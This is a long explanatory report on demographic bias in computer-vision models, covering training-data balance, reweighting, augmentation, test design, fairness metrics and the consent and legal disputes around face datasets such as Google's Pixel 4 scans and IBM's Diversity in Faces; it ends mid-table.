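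Neither recipe is reliable enough to copy exactly. With 6,000 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and the best of 89 mixes will look good partly by luck. One mix with 28% African people had a variance of 12.2, almost as high as the equal mix's.

The experiments that trained on one group at a time are more reliable because the researchers repeated each of them five times. ArcFace had accuracies between 75% and 86% across the four groups when trained only on African people, and between 59% and 72% when trained only on Asian people. Oddly, accuracy on Asian faces was lower after training on Asian people (71.8%) than after training on African people (75.0%) or Caucasian people (76.4%).

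A problem with the Asian training pictures seems the more plausible explanation, since African faces are unlikely to contain more information about Asian faces than Asian faces do. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces fill more of the frame in the training pictures than in the test pictures, while the sizes are similar for the other two groups. They suggest that this could explain part of the difference, but they didn't test it by cropping all the faces to the same size and retraining. If they are right, the training data was unequal across groups even though the dataset had equal numbers for each.

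They also compared two ways of adding 12,500 images of one group to a training set with 2,500 people per group and ten images per person. Adding five pictures of each person already in the group raised accuracy more than adding ten pictures each of 1,250 new people in 15 of 16 comparisons. Krafka and colleagues found the reverse for gaze estimation, where new people helped far more than extra frames. This may be because a face matcher has to learn what stays the same across pictures of one person, and ten pictures may be too few for that, whereas a gaze estimator's output should not depend on who the person is. The usual advice to add people rather than more pictures of each person is therefore less reliable for face matching.

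### Beards in the training data

Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, changed the mix of bearded and clean-shaven pictures in a training set without changing the people in it. Facial hair is easier to isolate than ethnicity because the same man can appear with and without a beard, whereas ethnic groups differ in many ways at once. The researchers found 5,000 men with at least twelve pictures of each kind on the web, and used twelve pictures per man, varying the proportion with beards. Every training set also contained the same 60,000 pictures of women. They trained a model five times on each set and tested it on mugshots.

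Their measure of accuracy, d-prime, is the distance between the average score of same-person pairs and that of different-person pairs, divided by the typical spread of the scores:

$$d' = \frac{\bar{X}_1 - \bar{X}_2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

A higher value means that the matcher separates the two kinds of pair better. The table gives the results for white men.

| Men's training pictures | Both test pictures clean-shaven | One bearded | Both bearded |
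|---|---|---|---|
| All clean-shaven | 5.35 | 4.76 | 5.36 |
| Half and half | 5.34 | 5.00 | 5.65 |
| All bearded | 5.16 | 4.52 | 5.50 |

Pairs with only one bearded picture did worst under every training mix. Ozturk and colleagues correctly conclude that balanced training did not remove the gap. Compared with training on only clean-shaven pictures, the half-and-half mix slightly widened the gap between the best and worst types of pair, from 0.60 to 0.65. But the score for the worst type rose by 0.24 and no type's score fell noticeably, so balance was still the better choice. In the gender experiment, by contrast, the gap narrowed but women gained almost nothing.

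Larger datasets raised d-prime for every kind of image pair, but the gap in d-prime also grew. With 120,000 training images, d-prime ranged from 5.00 for pairs of white men with a beard in one picture to 6.00 for pairs of African American men with beards in both. With 12 million images, these values were 7.95 and 11.01. A wider gap in d-prime doesn't necessarily mean greater unfairness, because d-prime isn't an error rate. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width and the threshold lay halfway between them, the error rates would be about 0.62% and 0.14% with the small dataset, and 0.0035% and practically zero with the large one. The difference between the groups' error rates would shrink to almost nothing, while their ratio would grow enormously. These rates are only illustrative, because real scores have more extreme values than bell curves.

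The mugshots also show that facial hair can distort a comparison between ethnic groups. After training on the 12 million images, the matcher was better at telling clean-shaven white men apart than clean-shaven African American men, but it did better on African American men than on white men when either picture showed a beard. An auditor could therefore reverse the result by choosing different test pictures.

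### Giving small groups more weight

Collecting new pictures is expensive, so developers often try to get more out of the ones they have. Akgül and colleagues tried three common methods on the gaze dataset Gaze360:

- Oversampling copies images from the smaller groups until every group has the same number.
- Resampling draws images at random during training, with a higher chance for images from small groups.
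- Loss reweighting multiplies the loss on each image by a number that is larger for small groups. By the researchers' formula, it was about 15 for people labelled Afro-American and 1.7 for people labelled Caucasian.

All of these reuse the same few Afro-American participants, either by training on them more often or by giving their errors more weight. The table gives average errors in degrees on Gaze360, with the Caucasian figure before the slash and the Afro-American figure after it.

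| Model | No correction | Oversampling | Resampling | Loss reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 9.8 / 10.7 | 10.0 / 11.5 | 10.1 / 11.3 | 9.9 / 10.7 |
| GazeTR | 10.2 / 11.7 | 10.3 / 11.7 | 10.2 / 11.6 | 10.1 / 11.8 |
| L2CS-Net | 10.4 / 11.8 | 10.4 / 11.6 | 10.6 / 11.6 | 10.6 / 11.6 |
| MCGaze | 10.3 / 11.7 | 10.1 / 12.3 | 10.1 / 11.4 | 18.5 / 16.8 |
| PureGaze | 10.7 / 12.3 | 10.7 / 11.8 | 11.0 / 11.7 | 10.8 / 12.0 |

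PureGaze benefited from all three methods. Resampling more than halved its gap, from 1.5° to 0.7°, although about a third of that reduction came from larger errors for Caucasian people. Oversampling slightly reduced PureGaze's errors for both groups, but it made CrossGaze less accurate for the group it was supposed to help. Loss reweighting narrowed CrossGaze's gap a little, but only because the model became less accurate for Caucasian people.

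The most extreme result came from MCGaze with loss reweighting, which reversed the gap in favour of Afro-American people but raised errors by more than 5° for them and by more than 8° for Caucasian people. This may have happened because a very large weight on a few images can make training unstable.

Akgül and colleagues also counted improvements across four measures of fairness, two datasets and several pairs of groups. Oversampling improved 68 of 160 results, and the other two methods improved 77 each. In theory, all three methods give every group the same total influence on training, so chance or technical details probably explain much of the difference in their results. For example, oversampling lengthens each pass through the data.

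Low contrast and uneven recording conditions may have caused the original gaps, and they could also explain the weak results. Giving low-contrast pictures more weight makes the model fit noise, and balancing the groups does not remove any differences in recording conditions. The researchers add that the model may confuse cues about ethnicity with cues about gaze, and that changing the weights might not separate them.

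All three explanations are plausible, but Akgül and colleagues did not test any of them. Low contrast would mean a high floor in the error curve. They could have checked its effect by measuring contrast around the eyes and comparing people with similar values.

### Weighting each person's skin tone

Weighting by group treats everybody in the group alike. In *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) instead gave each image its own weight, according to how rare its skin tone was. They worked with HAM10000, the mostly light-skinned collection of close-ups, in four steps:

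1. Mask the lesion and any hair, then compute the individual typology angle (ITA) of every remaining skin pixel.
2. Measure how far the image's spread of angles lies from the typical spread in the training data.
3. Estimate how many training images lie at a similar distance, using a smooth curve instead of fixed categories.
4. Multiply the loss on the image by a weight between 0 and 1, which is highest where images are rarest.

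Paxton and colleagues tried eleven ways of measuring the distance and three kinds of model. To judge fairness, they measured how strongly accuracy correlated with the number of similar training images. For ResNet50, this correlation became weaker with seven of the eleven distance measures. For the other two models, the results were mixed. With one distance measure, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.46 for ResNet50 but rose from 0.49 to 0.88 for MobileNetV2 and from 0.81 to 0.95 for a vision transformer. The researchers call the reductions consistent, which overstates these results.

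Their comparison with ordinary weighting by skin type shows how little the dataset can establish about dark skin. Of the 1,980 images they evaluated, 1,585 showed the lightest skin type and four showed the darkest. Weighting by type raised ResNet50's accuracy on the darkest type from 25% to 75%, or from one correct image to three. It lowered MobileNetV2's from two correct images to one.

The skin tone estimates are also doubtful. Paxton and colleagues report that accuracy fell among the "lightest" images as the ITA rose from 60° to 120°, but the usual ITA formula can't give an angle above 90°. Software can produce a larger angle only by extending the scale to pixels bluer than neutral grey, and skin rarely looks blue unless the camera or lamp made it so. Some of the rare tones that received extra weight may therefore be colour casts. If so, the method may make a classifier more robust to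 odd cameras, which is useful but different from treating patients with rare skin tones more fairly.

Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, tried to sort images from the same dataset by ITA and gave up. They inspected the images labelled dark and found that many were dark because of shadows, hair or the lesion itself.

### Changing the background of a picture

Image augmentation means training on altered copies of existing images. Developers have long rotated, cropped and brightened whole images, but they can also change only the part a model should ignore. In a close-up of a mole, for example, the surrounding skin shouldn't affect the diagnosis. But if the melanomas in the training data come from paler patients, the model can use pale skin as a sign of melanoma.

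To find the lesion in each picture, Attia and Mukherjee calculated which pixels had most influenced the classifier's prediction, corrected for the rulers that doctors often place in the picture, and treated the remaining influential area as the lesion. They then replaced everything else with textured artificial skin in one of six tones and retrained the classifier. To test the effect, they put each of 150 lesions on all six backgrounds. Changing the background altered the diagnosis in 19.8% of cases before retraining and 5.4% after.

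Realistic skin tones were unnecessary. A version trained with random backgrounds classified 81.6% of lesions correctly on new backgrounds, compared with 81.0% for the version with skin tones, a difference well within chance. Ozturk and colleagues found something similar with beards. Pasting real beard pixels onto clean-shaven faces helped no more than filling the same area with random pixels. In moderate amounts, the random pixels slightly raised d-prime for all kinds of pair. In both cases the benefit seems to come from making part of the picture useless as a clue. But a careless replacement can create a new clue. In an earlier version, Attia and Mukherjee filled the background with a single flat colour, and accuracy on textured new backgrounds was only 56%.

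Attia and Mukherjee collected 100 real images of lesions on dark skin, half of them melanomas. The classifier trained on images with artificial backgrounds classified 66 of them correctly, and the one trained without those backgrounds classified 64 correctly. Lesions can look different on dark skin, and repainting the skin around a lesion from a light-skinned patient does not reproduce those differences.

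A much simpler model did better on these images. Both of the classifiers above used a training set balanced by diagnosis, not by skin tone, with 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions. The same network trained on all 6,998 images classified 82 of the 100 correctly. Nearly all the extra images showed light skin, so this gain came from having more lesions, not from more patients with dark skin. The full set's different mix of diagnoses may also have helped. Still, discarding data to balance the training set appears to have hurt the group with the fewest images, as it did when Albiero and colleagues removed images of men.

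Attia and Mukherjee also report results without the 37 dark-skin images that looked least like the training data. The balanced classifier without new backgrounds was right on 81% of the remaining 63 images, compared with 64% of all 100. They argue that failures on the excluded images "cannot fairly be attributed to model quality". This distinction is useful to developers because it suggests that they need more data rather than a better model, but it doesn't help the patients in the excluded images, about 24 of which the classifier got wrong.

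### Rendered hands

Computer graphics can give every skin tone the same lighting, poses and cameras, which is impossible with recruited volunteers. In *Hi5*, Hasan, Ozel and colleagues (2024) rendered 583,000 images of hands to train models that locate 21 points on the fingers and palm. They combined six skin tones, in equal numbers, with a male and a female hand, 44 gestures and 111 real surroundings that also supplied the light. The software already stored the position of each joint, so nobody had to label the images. Rendering took about 48 hours on one graphics card and used about $4 of electricity.

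The researchers compared a model trained on 538,643 of these images with one trained on 10,000 real photographs, in which dark hands seemed rare. The table gives the average error in pixels on real hands of four skin tones.

| Training data | Dark | Medium | Fair | Very fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 29.4 | 28.4 | 28.0 | 21.8 |
| Rendered hands | 25.8 | 26.1 | 25.6 | 23.3 |

With the model trained on rendered hands, the gap in error between dark and very fair hands fell from 7.6 pixels to 2.5. About 70% of that drop came from smaller errors on dark hands, and the rest came from larger errors on very fair ones. Errors also fell for medium and fair hands, so most people would be better off with this model.

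There are good reasons to be cautious about the table. The test photographs had no labels for the joints, so Hasan and colleagues treated the output of Google's MediaPipe software as correct. If MediaPipe is less accurate on dark hands, the table partly measures agreement with its mistakes. Training on real photographs scored better for every skin tone on another measure, the average share of points within various distances of the reference. On a separate test with human labels, the error was 68 pixels after training on rendered hands and 38 after training on real ones, although the second model had an advantage because its training and test pictures came from the same collection. Each rendered image also helped much less than a real one, and training on 10,000 of them gave an error of 106 pixels on that test.

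The two models' training data differed in number of images, gestures and labelling style as well as skin tone, so the comparison can't show that the balance of skin tones narrowed the gap. Rendering would make a proper test easier. The researchers could render the same gestures in the same light with only the two palest skin tones, train the same model again and compare the results on dark hands.

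Even then, only skin tone would have become diverse. All the images show variations of one male and one female hand, with no signs of age and no rings. They cover six skin tones but only two hand shapes, so a model trained on them may still put a child's or an arthritic person's fingers in the wrong place. Image generators can produce more varied people, but they may introduce correlations of their own, like the one between pale skin and snow in the pictures that Lu used. A developer who relies on generated people needs to check which lighting and surroundings go with each skin tone, just as with photographs.

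## How to test a model on new people, rooms and cameras

A test reliably predicts how well a model will work on future pictures only if the test pictures differ from the training pictures in the ways that future pictures will. Developers have to decide which people, rooms and cameras to keep out of training, how many people to test, and how to compare error rates between groups. A poor choice on any of these can hide a large performance gap or make one appear where none exists.

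### How a random split leaks identity

Suppose a developer uses a random 80% of a dataset's pictures for training and the rest for testing. If every person has $m$ pictures, the chance that a test picture shows somebody with no pictures in the training data is about

$$0.2^{\,m-1}$$

With three pictures per person, 4% of the test pictures show people who are not in the training data. With twelve pictures per person, about the average in the skin tone dataset by Matias and colleagues, almost none do.

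The neural network described earlier fell from 91% accuracy to 36% on people it had not been trained on. The table shows how the same leak affects a much simpler model, which relies on colour statistics of the skin pixels. Accuracy is in percent, with each of the ten shades counted equally, so guessing would score 10%.

| Pixels used | Split | Regular test | Extra people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial skin | Random pictures | 88.9 | 16.8 |
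| Cheeks and nose only | Random pictures | 87.9 | 19.6 |
| Facial skin | People kept separate | 33.1 | 32.2 |
| Cheeks and nose only | People kept separate | 29.0 | 29.4 |

Cropping the picture to the cheeks and nose barely reduced the leak. The colours in a small patch of skin, under one lamp and through one camera, are apparently distinctive enough to link two pictures from the same session, so a developer can't solve the problem by removing the background or the shape of the face. When no person appeared in both the training and test sets, the regular test result was within about a percentage point of the result on the extra people.

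The random split also produced a worse model, with 17% accuracy on the extra people instead of 32%. This is probably because developers choose a model's settings by testing them on validation pictures, and if those pictures show people from the training data, settings that favour memorising will score best. The validation set should therefore also exclude anyone who appears in the training data.

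### Leaving out cameras and sites

The data to leave out of training depends on what will be new when customers use the product. A company that sells an eye tracker built into its own headset mainly needs to leave out some people. One that sells an app for any phone also needs to leave out whole phone models. One that sells diagnostic software to hospitals should leave out whole sites, because a new hospital has new patients, rooms and cameras, and often its own way of labelling diseases.

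Many projects have too few sites to set several aside permanently. With five hospitals, a developer can train the model five times, each time on a different set of four, and test it on the one left out. Reporting all five results can reveal a hospital where the model fails, which an average could hide. The final product can still use the data from all five.

Matias and colleagues also tested their neural network on whole datasets they had not used for training. It chose the exact shade for 43% of pictures of new people from its own source datasets, but for only 26% on Casual Conversations v2 and 27% on Meta's FACET. The share within one shade fell from 87% to about 70%. New cameras and rooms may explain part of the drop. But different annotators labelled the other datasets, and people often disagree about the exact shade, so some of the errors may be differences of opinion. Leaving out a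 whole site gives a more realistic estimate of performance than leaving out people, but makes it harder to find the cause of a failure.

### What a small group can show

If a model makes no errors on 30 people from some group, it is tempting to conclude that it works for that group. But a model with a true error rate of 9.5% would still pass 30 independent trials without an error one time in twenty. In general, the highest error rate that remains plausible after $n$ trials without an error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

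$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is good for 30 or more trials. Getting the limit down to 1% takes about 300 people, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. The formula also applies to sites. A model that works at all five hospitals in a test might still fail at up to 45% of hospitals.

The 1,234 intersectional groups in FHIBE have a median of nine images. If a model made no errors on nine independent images, its true error rate could still be as high as 28%. The images in a group are not independent, because most people submitted several. If nine images show two people, and two images of the same person have a correlation of 0.5, they give about as much information as three independent images. The upper limit on the error rate is then about 63%, so a result with no errors is very little evidence that the model works well for that group.

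Comparing groups takes even more people. A test needs about 760 independent people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 3%.

Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. Suppose a model's true error rate is 5% for each of 100 groups, and a developer tests 30 people from each. On average, about 21 groups will have no errors, and one or two will have at least five, an apparent error rate of 17% or more. Somebody who reports only the best and worst groups will describe a large gap that does not exist.

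When Xiang and colleagues looked for the best-served and worst-served groups, they considered only groups with at least ten people and divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of pairs they compared. With 20 groups, for example, there are 190 pairs, so the threshold for each would be about 0.03%. This prevents most false alarms, but it probably also caused the researchers to miss some real gaps between small groups.

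### Results from FHIBE

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing models on eight tasks, including finding faces, matching them and locating body joints. People aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry appeared more often in the groups with the best results. People aged 50 and over, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry appeared more often in the groups with the worst.

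These are only tendencies, and individual models can differ greatly, so a company can't assume that its own model has the same weak points as a published one. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on people of African ancestry with type II skin and he/him pronouns. Another detector, MTCNN, did best on people of African ancestry with type II skin and she/her pronouns, and worst on people of European ancestry with type IV skin and he/him pronouns.

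The gaps were much larger between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one of them. This is partly because a group's error rate is an average over its subgroups, so at least one subgroup's error rate must be at least as high as the whole group's, and partly because small subgroups vary more by chance. Still, the result is another good reason to record ancestry alongside skin tone.

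The researchers also looked for causes by testing which recorded attributes were associated with errors. RetinaFace found faces less reliably when no hair was visible. In these images, people with he/him pronouns were often bald, while those with she/her pronouns usually wore a close-fitting head covering that left the outline of the face clear. Models that divide a face into parts, such as lips and eyebrows, did worse on older people, largely because they had trouble with grey and white facial hair.

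All three face matchers tested, ArcFace, CurricularFace and FaceNet, were less accurate for people with she/her pronouns. Xiang and colleagues traced this gap to more varied hairstyles among these people. They suggest making matchers robust to changes of hairstyle instead of simply collecting more pictures of women. That would be cheaper and spare people from more data collection.

But hairstyle probably isn't the whole explanation, because the mugshot research described earlier found a gap even among pictures with similar forehead hair. The FHIBE analysis also found only a correlation, and women who change their hairstyle between two pictures may have changed in other ways too. Photographing the same women on the same day with their hair up and down would be a more direct test.

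On many tasks, models did better on FHIBE than on photographs collected from the web, probably because FHIBE's pictures are more uniform. Good results on FHIBE should therefore give a developer only limited reassurance.

### Why FHIBE and FACET disagree

FACET is a fairness benchmark from Meta with 31,702 images. When Xiang and colleagues tested models that find people in a picture, the models were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE and for people with lighter skin on FACET. A company could therefore make its product look better for either group by choosing the benchmark.

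Differences in how much of the body is visible can produce such a conflict even if skin tone has no effect. Suppose a detector finds 99% of fully visible people and 80% of partly hidden ones, whatever their skin tone. In one dataset, 10% of the dark-skinned people and 30% of the light-skinned people are partly hidden. The detector will find 97.1% of the dark-skinned people and 93.3% of the light-skinned people. A dataset with the opposite proportions will reverse the result.

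FHIBE's labels let researchers check for such a confounder. Annotators marked 33 points on each body, from the nose to the feet, and recorded which were visible. The Faster R-CNN detector's accuracy rose with the number of visible points. Among images with many visible points, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between skin tones.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that most of the gap came from people whose bodies were partly hidden. One group may have been hidden more often, as in the invented example, or the detector may do worse for one skin tone when less of the body is visible. Comparing the groups again among images with few visible points would help separate these explanations. The second would matter a great deal for a car's pedestrian detector, since pedestrians often stand behind parked cars.

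The check also doesn't fully explain the result on FACET. FHIBE and FACET differ in many other ways, including geography. About 45% of FHIBE's images come from Africa and 4% from Europe, compared with roughly 3% and 50% for FACET.

### What a test set has to balance

Test sets for comparing groups often contain equal numbers of people and images from each group. Wu and Bowyer (2023) argue in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* that this is the wrong thing to balance. They drew samples of 200, 100 and 50 people from each of eight groups, with 15 to 25 images per person, and the distributions of similarity scores barely changed with the number of people. A false match rate is a share of comparisons, so testing more people makes the estimate more precise but does not systematically raise or lower it.

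It matters much more whether one group's pictures are darker, blurrier or taken from the side. Mislabelled pictures matter too. If a dataset lists two different women under one name, a matcher that correctly tells them apart is scored as making a false non-match.

Wu and Bowyer therefore built a new test set, BA-test, from the web photographs in VGGFace2. They removed blurry and low-quality images, then kept only faces turned no more than 20° from the camera and within a middle range of brightness. They also used two face matchers to find pictures filed under the wrong name. The final set has 177,227 images of 8,321 people, but the groups differ greatly in size, with 3,631 white men and only 188 Black women.

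BFW, an older test set with equal numbers from each group, also comes from VGGFace2. The table gives each group's false match rate (FMR) as a multiple of the rate for white men in the same collection.

| Group | BFW | VGGFace2 | BA-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 27 | 16 |
| Black women | 36 | 31 | 30 |
| Indian women | 33 | 27 | 25 |
| Indian men | 32 | 17 | 14 |
| Asian men | 23 | 14 | 10 |
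| Black men | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| White women | 8 | 3 | 2 |

On BFW, Asian women have the highest rate, at 53 times that of white men. On BA-test, Black women have the highest rate, and the rate for Asian women is 16 times that of white men. So which group appears worst off depends on how the pictures were selected. But large gaps remain on BA-test, so differences in pose, brightness and image quality can't fully explain them.

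The middle column weakens the case for careful balancing because, for every group, most of the drop from BFW to BA-test already appears in VGGFace2. BFW's selection of pictures seems to have widened the gaps, and Wu and Bowyer's filters left them only slightly narrower than in VGGFace2.

Balancing one factor can also widen a gap. Men in these pictures have a larger visible face area than women, partly because the software counts a beard as skin. When Wu and Bowyer kept only pairs of pictures with closely matching face areas, the gap between men's and women's scores on same-person pairs shrank by 24% on average. When they also removed all men with facial hair, the gap for Black people grew to about twice its original size, apparently because one difference between men and women had been hiding the effect of another.

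The purpose of the test determines whether to balance the pictures. A researcher who wants to know whether a matcher has trouble with certain faces should compare them in equally good pictures. A border agency that wants to know who will get stuck at its gates should include the bad lighting and awkward angles that occur there. BA-test contains no badly underexposed faces, so it cannot show whether poor light reduces accuracy more for dark-skinned people.

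### Testing with volunteers

International standards distinguish three kinds of test for systems that identify people. A technology test runs software on stored pictures. An operational test measures a system in real use, where testers often know little about the users. In a scenario test, volunteers use the complete system in a controlled imitation of the real setting, and researchers can record each person's age, height and skin tone.

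*Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario test of two kiosks that photograph travellers, both already in limited use. Each of 624 volunteers stood in front of kiosk A and then kiosk B. Kiosk A failed to get a usable picture of two people (0.32%), and kiosk B failed for 44 (7.05%).

Kiosk B failed for 9.4% of Black volunteers and 4.0% of white ones, for 15% of people with glasses, and for 24% of people with a head covering. The researchers had measured everyone's skin with a colorimeter, so they could fit a statistical model to separate the effect of skin lightness from those of age, glasses and head coverings. Skin lightness predicted failures better than race did. For a person of average age without glasses or a head covering, the estimated failure rate was 8.0% with the darkest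 skin in the sample and 0.45% with the lightest.

Kiosk B used an old face detector from OpenCV, a free software library. To find out whether the detector was the cause, the researchers ran it and two other free ones on kiosk A's pictures and on well-lit portraits they had taken of the same volunteers. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which each detector failed to find the face.

| Pictures | Old OpenCV detector | Dlib detector | Neural network detector |
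|---|---|---|---|
| Well-lit portraits | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Kiosk A | 8.36 | 4.02 | 0.00 |

The old detector did almost as badly on kiosk A's pictures as kiosk B had done in the test, so the detector is the likely cause of kiosk B's poor results. On these pictures, its estimated failure rate was 24% for the darkest skin and 0.3% for the lightest. The 24% estimate has a standard error of eight percentage points because few volunteers had skin that dark. Height had the largest effect on dlib, with an estimated failure rate of 23% for the tallest volunteers and almost zero for the shortest.

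A technology test on the well-lit portraits would have found almost nothing wrong with any of the detectors. Even a test of the face matcher on kiosk B's own pictures would have missed the problem, because the data would not include people whose faces the kiosk never captured. If the matcher wrongly rejected 1% of people of every skin tone, its FNMR would be the same for all of them. But counting failed captures, the kiosk would turn away about 9% of people with the darkest skin, compared with 1.4% of those with the lightest.

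To fix this, Kiosk B's makers only needed to know that they should switch to the neural network detector, which was free, could run in the same OpenCV library and found every face. They did not need a more varied training set.

### When fairness measures disagree

People usually want a single number for the gap between groups' error rates, but even with two groups, the difference can shrink while the ratio grows. In Wu and Bowyer's tests, the difference in false non-match rate between Asian women and white men fell from 21 percentage points with the weakest matcher to 9 with the strongest, while the ratio rose from 2.5 to 8.

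With more than two groups, there are more ways to summarise the gap. NIST publishes several side by side, including the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's, the ratio of the worst to the average, and the Gini coefficient. NIST defines the last as the average difference between groups divided by the average rate:

$$G = \frac{\text{mean of } |x_i - x_j| \text{ over all pairs of groups}}{\bar{x}}$$

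Economists use a version with an extra factor of one half to measure income inequality. The table shows all three measures for invented numbers of false matches per 100,000 comparisons. Lower values are better.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Worst to best | Worst to average | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| System Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 17 | 3.4 | 2.13 | 0.75 |

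Both systems average eight false matches. System Y is fairer by the worst-to-best ratio, and system X is fairer by the other two measures. X's ratio is high because it works unusually well for one group, which harms nobody. With Y, one group has more than three times as many false matches as everyone else. Most people would probably think X fairer, so the worst-to-best ratio is misleading here. It also ignores every group in the middle, and it is undefined if the best group has no false matches.

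Like variance, all three measures improve if the best-served group does worse and the other groups stay the same. For example, they would improve for X if group 1's false matches rose from 2 to 5. A system with 1,000 false matches for every group would get a perfect score on all three. A fairness measure is therefore useful only when reported with the error rates.

Combining false matches and false non-matches in one score is even harder, because someone has to decide how much weight to give each. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) traces several attempts, beginning with NIST's Inequity Rate, which combines the largest ratio for each kind of error. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) describes an audit of two earlier measures on 126 algorithms. Both measures had drawbacks, so the researchers proposed a score based on the Gini coefficient.

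In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tried to measure conflicts between such metrics. He calculated accuracy, false positives and false negatives for four groups of people, then combined the differences between these measures into an index where 0 means perfect agreement. The index was 1.10 to 1.14 for the face matcher FaceNet and 0.99 to 1.05 for ArcFace, which he calls substantial disagreement.

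This is weak evidence. Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, so the study did not measure demographic bias. The index also seems faulty. In his example table, all three measures give the same ranking from best to worst: A, B, C, D. Yet his formula gives about 0.9 for that table, because it does not account for high accuracy being good and high error rates being bad. If accuracy is replaced by the share of wrong answers, the index falls to about 0.02.

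The testing company Fime, with academic partners, compared 19 fairness measures under varied conditions. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* reports that the measures can lead to different conclusions and that the right choice depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, describes the same research as showing that no single measure is reliable. Fime sells testing services, so it has a commercial interest in presenting fairness as complicated, but the invented table above shows that measures can disagree.

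A company that can choose among 19 measures after seeing its results will probably find one that makes its product look fair. Buyers can guard against this by naming the measure before the test and asking for each group's error rates and the number of people tested. For a phone lock, the most useful figure may be the false non-match rate of the worst-served group, since those customers will be locked out most often.

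## Consent, exploitation and legal duties in collecting images of people

To report error rates for every group, developers need pictures of people from every group, including those earlier datasets left out. A recruiter with a quota of dark-skinned volunteers has a reason to look for people who will agree quickly and for little pay, and they may be the people who most need money. Developers can also take pictures from the web without asking anyone. Two projects meant to make face recognition work for more people ran into these problems in 2019.

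### Face scans for Google's Pixel 4

Google wanted its Pixel 4 phone to unlock for faces of every skin tone. It hired contractors through the staffing agency Randstad to scan volunteers' faces in exchange for $5 gift cards. On 2 October 2019, the New York Daily News published accounts of the project from unnamed workers, which The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* (2019) summarises. One former worker said contractors in Atlanta were told to find homeless Black people because they were less likely to talk to the media. Another said contractors in California were told to look for homeless people and students, who would probably want the gift cards. Several said Randstad managers urged them to rush people through the consent forms and to claim that the phone was not recording.

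Managers also allegedly set daily quotas and encouraged contractors to describe the scan as a "selfie game", according to Sidney Fussell's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (Route Fifty, 2019). Some students later told the Daily News that they did not remember hearing Google's name.

Google suspended the project and began an investigation. In an email to colleagues, two executives confirmed that the company had wanted a diverse sample, but said it had told contractors to obtain consent and explain the purpose. Randstad did not respond to The New York Times. Google later told the television station WTSP that the conduct had violated its training, scripts and policies on voluntary studies. It said it would collect data only on its own sites in future.

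Google paid for face scans and wanted a range of skin tones, and somebody broke its rules. Google did not say in its statement what the contractors had done. The claims that they sought out homeless people and lied about recording still rest on the accounts of unnamed workers, one of whom also said that no Google manager was present when the order about homeless people was given.

If the workers' accounts are right, the consent was poor because volunteers did not know what they were agreeing to, and because somebody who needs money for food is in a weak position to refuse. An honest script would solve only the first problem. Fussell doubts that paying people more would solve the second, because companies could still compete to buy data from the most vulnerable people. The benefits would also go mostly to others, since few homeless people buy new flagship phones.

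Collecting scans only on Google's sites should make contractors easier to supervise. It may also make the data less varied, because fewer kinds of people visit a company's offices and the rooms there have similar lighting.

### IBM's Diversity in Faces

IBM released Diversity in Faces in early 2019 to help researchers measure how varied their own face datasets were. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington describes its origins in *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022). In 2014, Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, published about 100 million photographs that people had uploaded to the site. IBM took one million of them and measured features of the faces, such as the distances between facial features, symmetry and skin colour. Researchers could get the dataset for free if they promised to use it only for non-commercial research and not to identify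 anyone in it.

IBM used only photographs with a Creative Commons licence, through which a photographer allows others to reuse a picture. The licence covers copyright, not the privacy of the people shown. As Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) points out, many photographers had never imagined this use, and the people in the pictures had not consented. Adam Harvey analysed a sample for *IBM Diversity in Faces* (2021) and found "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" among the ten most common tags. Tim Janecyk, a photographer who later sued, had photographed people on the streets of Chicago and did not know most of their names, so he could not have asked for their consent on IBM's behalf.

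IBM replied that photographers and the people they had photographed could opt out. But according to NBC News reporting summarised in Robitzki's *Finders Keepers*, people had no way to find out whether they were in the dataset, because IBM sent it only to research teams. IBM deleted only four of the more than 1,000 pictures by one photographer.

Removing a picture from IBM's version would not have removed it from copies that other people had downloaded either. In February 2019, for example, a contractor for Microsoft downloaded the dataset to help evaluate face recognition software that the company was considering buying, which seems to conflict with IBM's ban on commercial use. He decided the pictures were unsuitable, and Microsoft could not later confirm where he had stored them. An intern at Microsoft also downloaded a copy and rejected it.

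### The lawsuits and Illinois law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to inform people and obtain a written release before collecting their biometric identifiers, which include scans of face geometry but not photographs. In 2020, Illinois residents whose pictures were in the Diversity in Faces dataset sued IBM and four companies that had allegedly obtained it. IBM argued that the exception for photographs protected it, but a judge disagreed and let most of the claims proceed, as Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld* reports.

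The table shows how the five cases ended, based on Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* and, for Google, MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025).

| Company | Outcome |
|---|---|
| IBM | Both sides agreed to end the case |
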